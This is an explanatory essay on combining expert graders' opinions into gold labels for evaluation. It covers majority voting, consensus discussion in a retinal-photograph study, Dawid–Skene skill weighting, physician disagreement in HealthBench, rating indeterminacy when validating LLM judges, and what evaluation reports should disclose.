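Majority voting is the simplest way to turn several opinions into one gold label. It works well when experts make mistakes independently. If each of three doctors catches 78% of the cases of a disease, and their misses are unrelated, at least two of them will catch about 88%. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the doctors share. The threshold doesn't have to be a majority. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, it discarded a task if even one of three reviewers raised a serious objection, which makes sense when keeping a bad task does more harm than losing a good one.

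In another common procedure, two people grade independently and a senior colleague settles their disagreements. The senior colleague reads only the disputed items, which saves time but leaves shared mistakes uncorrected. If each grader independently misses 22% of cases, both will miss about 5%, and the senior colleague will never see those.

A panel can also discuss each dispute until everyone agrees. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared this method with voting, using 1,958 photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists independently graded each photograph for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale from none to the most severe. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until they agreed.

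The researchers treated the consensus as correct and checked how many cases of moderate or worse disease the earlier grades had caught.

| Grades before discussion | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|
| Individual specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority of the three | 88.1% |

Graders found the remaining 11.9% of cases only through discussion. The majority grades and the consensus grades still had a weighted kappa of 0.91, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit when grades are close. Most photographs were healthy or easy to grade, so the overall figure hid the misses among the patients who mattered most, and most readers would wrongly conclude from it that discussion was unnecessary.

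Graders disagreed partly because of mistakes and partly because the grades were not precisely defined. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a retina specialist then examined the 193 on which their majority grade differed from the consensus. In 36% of these, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like disease. Discussion among the retina specialists corrected mistakes, but some of their disputes came from grey areas in the definition of each grade, and many of these disappeared once the specialists had agreed on more precise definitions.

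The better labels also made it easier for the researchers to see whether a change improved their AI model. When they gave the model sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus labels, but only slightly against the majority labels. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who had tested the model only on the majority labels might have dropped a worthwhile improvement.

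This is good evidence in favor of discussion, but it has limits. Krause and colleagues had no outside test of who was right, so they could not have detected a mistake that a confident specialist talked the others into. The panel also didn't discuss photographs that all three had agreed on, so a case they all missed would count as healthy. And the specialists said they had been more precise than in everyday practice, so a "moderate" grade from the panel may not match one from a clinic.

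Discussion also takes a lot of experts' time. Krause and colleagues used it on fewer than 6,000 photographs and trained the model on more than 1.6 million with ordinary labels. The small set was enough to tune and test the model, which is probably the best use of a panel's time.

### Weighting graders by skill

A majority vote counts everyone equally. Suppose two graders who are each right 60% of the time pass an answer, and one who is right 90% of the time fails it. Assume that they make their mistakes independently and that, before anyone has graded it, the answer is as likely to deserve a pass as a fail. If it deserves a pass, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If it deserves a fail, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. The probability of a pass is therefore

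0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.20

The majority chose "pass", but "fail" is four times as likely. Over many answers, a majority vote of these three graders would be right 79% of the time, less often than the best grader alone. Six of the weaker graders would all have to say "pass" to outweigh a "fail" from the strong one. The starting odds matter too. If nine answers in ten normally deserve a pass, the original three verdicts leave a 69% chance that this one does.

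The calculation needs each grader's accuracy, and evaluators often have no answer key to measure it with. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where clinicians' notes contain errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Their method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the graders:

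1. Estimate the correct answer to each item from everyone's grades.
2. Compare each grader with those estimates to get the grader's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to graders who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The estimated answers are probabilities. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which is about combining the verdicts of AI judges, gives the formulas for pass-or-fail grades. One of the error rates in step 2 comes from the share of deserved passes that grader k actually passes:

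Σₙ qₙbₙₖ / Σₙ qₙ

Here qₙ is the current probability that answer n deserves a pass, and bₙₖ is 1 if grader k passed it and 0 otherwise. The example answer, with a probability of 0.20, would count as one fifth of a deserved pass and four fifths of a deserved fail. A matching formula covers the fails.

The graders' own answers can be used to judge their accuracy, because how often they agree depends on how accurate they are. In the example, the two weak graders agree with each other 52% of the time, and each agrees with the strong grader 58% of the time. If all three make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on passes and fails, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit those figures are 60% for each weak grader and 90% for the strong one. But this method needs a lot of data. With 100 answers, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 6-point gap between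 52% and 58% could easily be luck.

Because the method estimates errors on passes and fails separately, it can account for how strict a grader is as well as how skilled. Suppose a strict doctor passes half of the good explanations and only 2% of the bad ones. A pass from that doctor multiplies the odds that an explanation is good by 25, while a fail cuts them roughly in half. A grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the right answer has no effect on the result.

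Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to labels for the meanings of 45 words, with up to 25 online workers labelling each sentence. For most sentences the model gave one meaning a high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. But these probabilities are reliable only if the workers made their mistakes independently. Passonneau and Carpenter describe another project in which annotators tended to overlook the same difficult names. Weighting makes such errors worse, because people who make the same mistakes will look skilled.

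A single AI system can also take the place of a panel. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts the method to an AI that reads pathology slides and labels each one several times from different views. The method found the AI's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without an answer key.

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every item has one true answer, which is reasonable for a tissue sample. *DAiSEE* (2016) used the same method to produce a "correct" label for how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people looked in short videos. If two viewers disagree about whether someone looks slightly or very bored, the method counts at least one of them as wrong.

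### Physicians grading AI answers

In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, physicians judged whether an AI model's answer met a particular criterion, such as one about referring emergencies. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no grades from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

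The physicians' raw agreement was 77.5%. But they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%, and kappa is only about 0.36. HealthBench reports lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. Agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1, acting as an automated judge, fell in the same range. When a judge agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, their grades can't show whether it is better than they are or only as good, because it would get about the same score either way.

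Differences in physicians' strictness explain little of their disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades and the criterion for 15.8%; the remaining 81.8% depended on neither. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of splits by 0.06 percentage points.

Even so, 2.4% is enough to distort a comparison between chatbots. It means a physician one standard deviation stricter than average would mark about 69% of criteria as met instead of 76%. If a strict physician graded one chatbot and a lenient one graded another, the gap between the chatbots' scores could be off by 13 points, no matter how many answers they graded. The hospital can avoid this by having the same doctors grade both chatbots.

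Missing information had a larger effect. A separate panel of physicians had marked some conversations as lacking context or containing ambiguous wording, and graders disagreed on 28.0% of the cases from those conversations. Where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4%, compared with 13.2% where the panel saw no uncertainty. Physicians apparently can agree on how to grade an answer to a question that medicine hasn't settled, but they have more trouble when they must guess the patient's age or what the patient meant to ask. This is a reason to rewrite unclear cases rather than hire more graders, though rewriting won't remove most of the disagreement, because the panel's uncertainty categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in it.

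Most of the rest is unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure slips. They suggest that slips might account for 20% to 40% of the 81.8%, judging by the pathologists who re-examined biopsies. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every split is a tie and nobody can tell which view most physicians would share.

### Disagreement as information

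Voting, discussion, adjudication and weighting all produce a single gold label. Aroyo and Welty criticised that goal in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), an essay on seven "myths" of human annotation. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the essay traces disagreement to ambiguous material, incomplete guidelines and differences between annotators, and rejects the assumption that each item has one true label. They also cite Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) for the view that such variation is inherent in the tasks, not just noise.

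Keeping the full set of votes lets a score reflect how much the experts disagreed. If ten doctors grade two explanations and the votes are 10–0 and 6–4 in favour, majority rule records both as "pass". A score based on those labels penalises an automated judge equally for failing either one, even though failing the first is probably a mistake and failing the second matches the grade given by four of the ten doctors.

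Using a single panel's labels can also make a score seem more reliable than it is. Suppose two panels agree on 70% of their yes-or-no labels, and a program agrees with the first panel on 70% of the items. The program will agree with the second panel on 100% of the items if it disagrees with the first panel on the same items as the second panel does, but on only 40% if it disagrees only on other items. If a company reported only the first panel's figure, readers could not tell how well the program agreed with the second.

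### Letting raters mark every acceptable answer

Keeping every rater's vote doesn't help if the question gave raters no way to express doubt. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater would consider more than one rating reasonable. It compares forced choice, where the rater must pick one option, with a format where the rater marks every acceptable option.

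In a hypothetical set of 100 borderline chatbot replies, human raters find both "toxic" and "not toxic" acceptable for every reply, but pick "not toxic" each time they are forced to choose. Judge A also finds both labels acceptable but picks "toxic" when forced. Judge B finds only "not toxic" acceptable. On forced choices, B agrees with the humans on all 100 replies and A on none, so the usual validation would select B, even though A's assessment of the replies is the same as the humans'. A developer who used B to block anything a reasonable person could call toxic would let all 100 replies through.

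An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how much AI judges vary in this respect. The researchers estimated how likely a judge that had chosen the negative option was to have also accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

Guerdan and colleagues then tested the effect on the choice of judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. They checked how well the chosen judge filtered content and how accurately it estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement did up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing all the acceptable answers. In the fluency task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and using the higher-ranked model added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share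 of fluent summaries. Sometimes the choice of measure made no difference. In a task on whether one sentence follows from another, for example, a standard measure identified the best judge.

The study's main weakness is that it had no data from people who marked every answer they found acceptable. Its datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the probability that people would have accepted a second option, using the range they had found in AI judges. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of votes, did nearly as well as theirs until that probability reached 0.2 to 0.3. How much a developer would gain from the researchers' measure therefore depends on how often human raters would accept a second option, which the study didn't measure.

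The remedies take little enough effort to be worth trying anyway. A developer can add a "maybe" option and explain exactly when to use it. If forced-choice ratings already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample is nearly as good as starting again. In the simulations, 100 pairs of ratings were enough. Someone still has to decide how to use the results, because statistics alone can't determine whether to block a reply when a tenth of raters find "toxic" an acceptable rating or only when half do.

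### Disputes that have a right answer

The retinal photographs show why it is dangerous to treat all disagreement as information, since some of it is error. A dark spot is either a microaneurysm or dust on the lens. If it is a microaneurysm and only one of three specialists sees it, a label of "one third diseased" accurately records their opinions but misdescribes the patient. The patients whose disease individual specialists missed were ill however much the specialists disagreed.

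The HealthBench results also count against the idea that most disagreement reflects equally good answers, since physicians did not disagree more often when there was real medical uncertainty. But physicians can be sure of the medicine and still disagree about how much an answer should warn a frightened patient, and the panel's categories were not designed to detect that. Law offers clearer cases, such as the three Thai bar examiners who split between coherent readings of an answer, though none had overlooked anything.

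Discussion can help separate the two kinds of dispute. The doctor who failed the chatbot's explanation could point to the sentence that caused the problem. If the other two say they missed it and change their grades, the disagreement came from a slip, and the hospital should correct the label. If they had seen the sentence and thought it acceptable, the rubric may be vague, and the hospital should clarify it and have the explanation graded again. If the doctors still disagree after that, the split is worth recording, because a majority vote would hide it and further pressure to agree might only make a doctor give in without being persuaded.

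### What a report should disclose

Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey of 135 papers on evaluating computer-generated text, and only 18% of them analyzed agreement between annotators. Without that analysis, readers can't tell whether a gold label was carefully established or is one person's opinion.

A report should give the number of raters per item as well as the total. HealthBench, for example, had 186 physicians but usually only two per case. The report should also describe the raters' backgrounds, because a retina specialist and a general ophthalmologist may miss different things.

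Agreement figures should use the ratings experts gave before any discussion. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe a set of rated summaries on which the experts' kappa was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second. The second figure describes the finished labels, but the first is a better guide to what a new expert would say. If many ratings are the same, the report should also include the full table of verdicts.

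The rule for ties can matter more than any of this. If every HealthBench case had two graders, both would have marked the criterion as met in about 66% of cases. Counting ties as passes instead of failures would raise the pass rate from about 66% to about 88%, without any grader changing their judgement.

Finally, a report should list the items that the experts could not resolve and show how much they affect the score. Suppose radiologists recheck the brochure's 1,000 X-rays and can't settle 40 of them, and the program is right on 890 of the other 960. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is then between 89% and 93%, depending on the correct labels for those 40.
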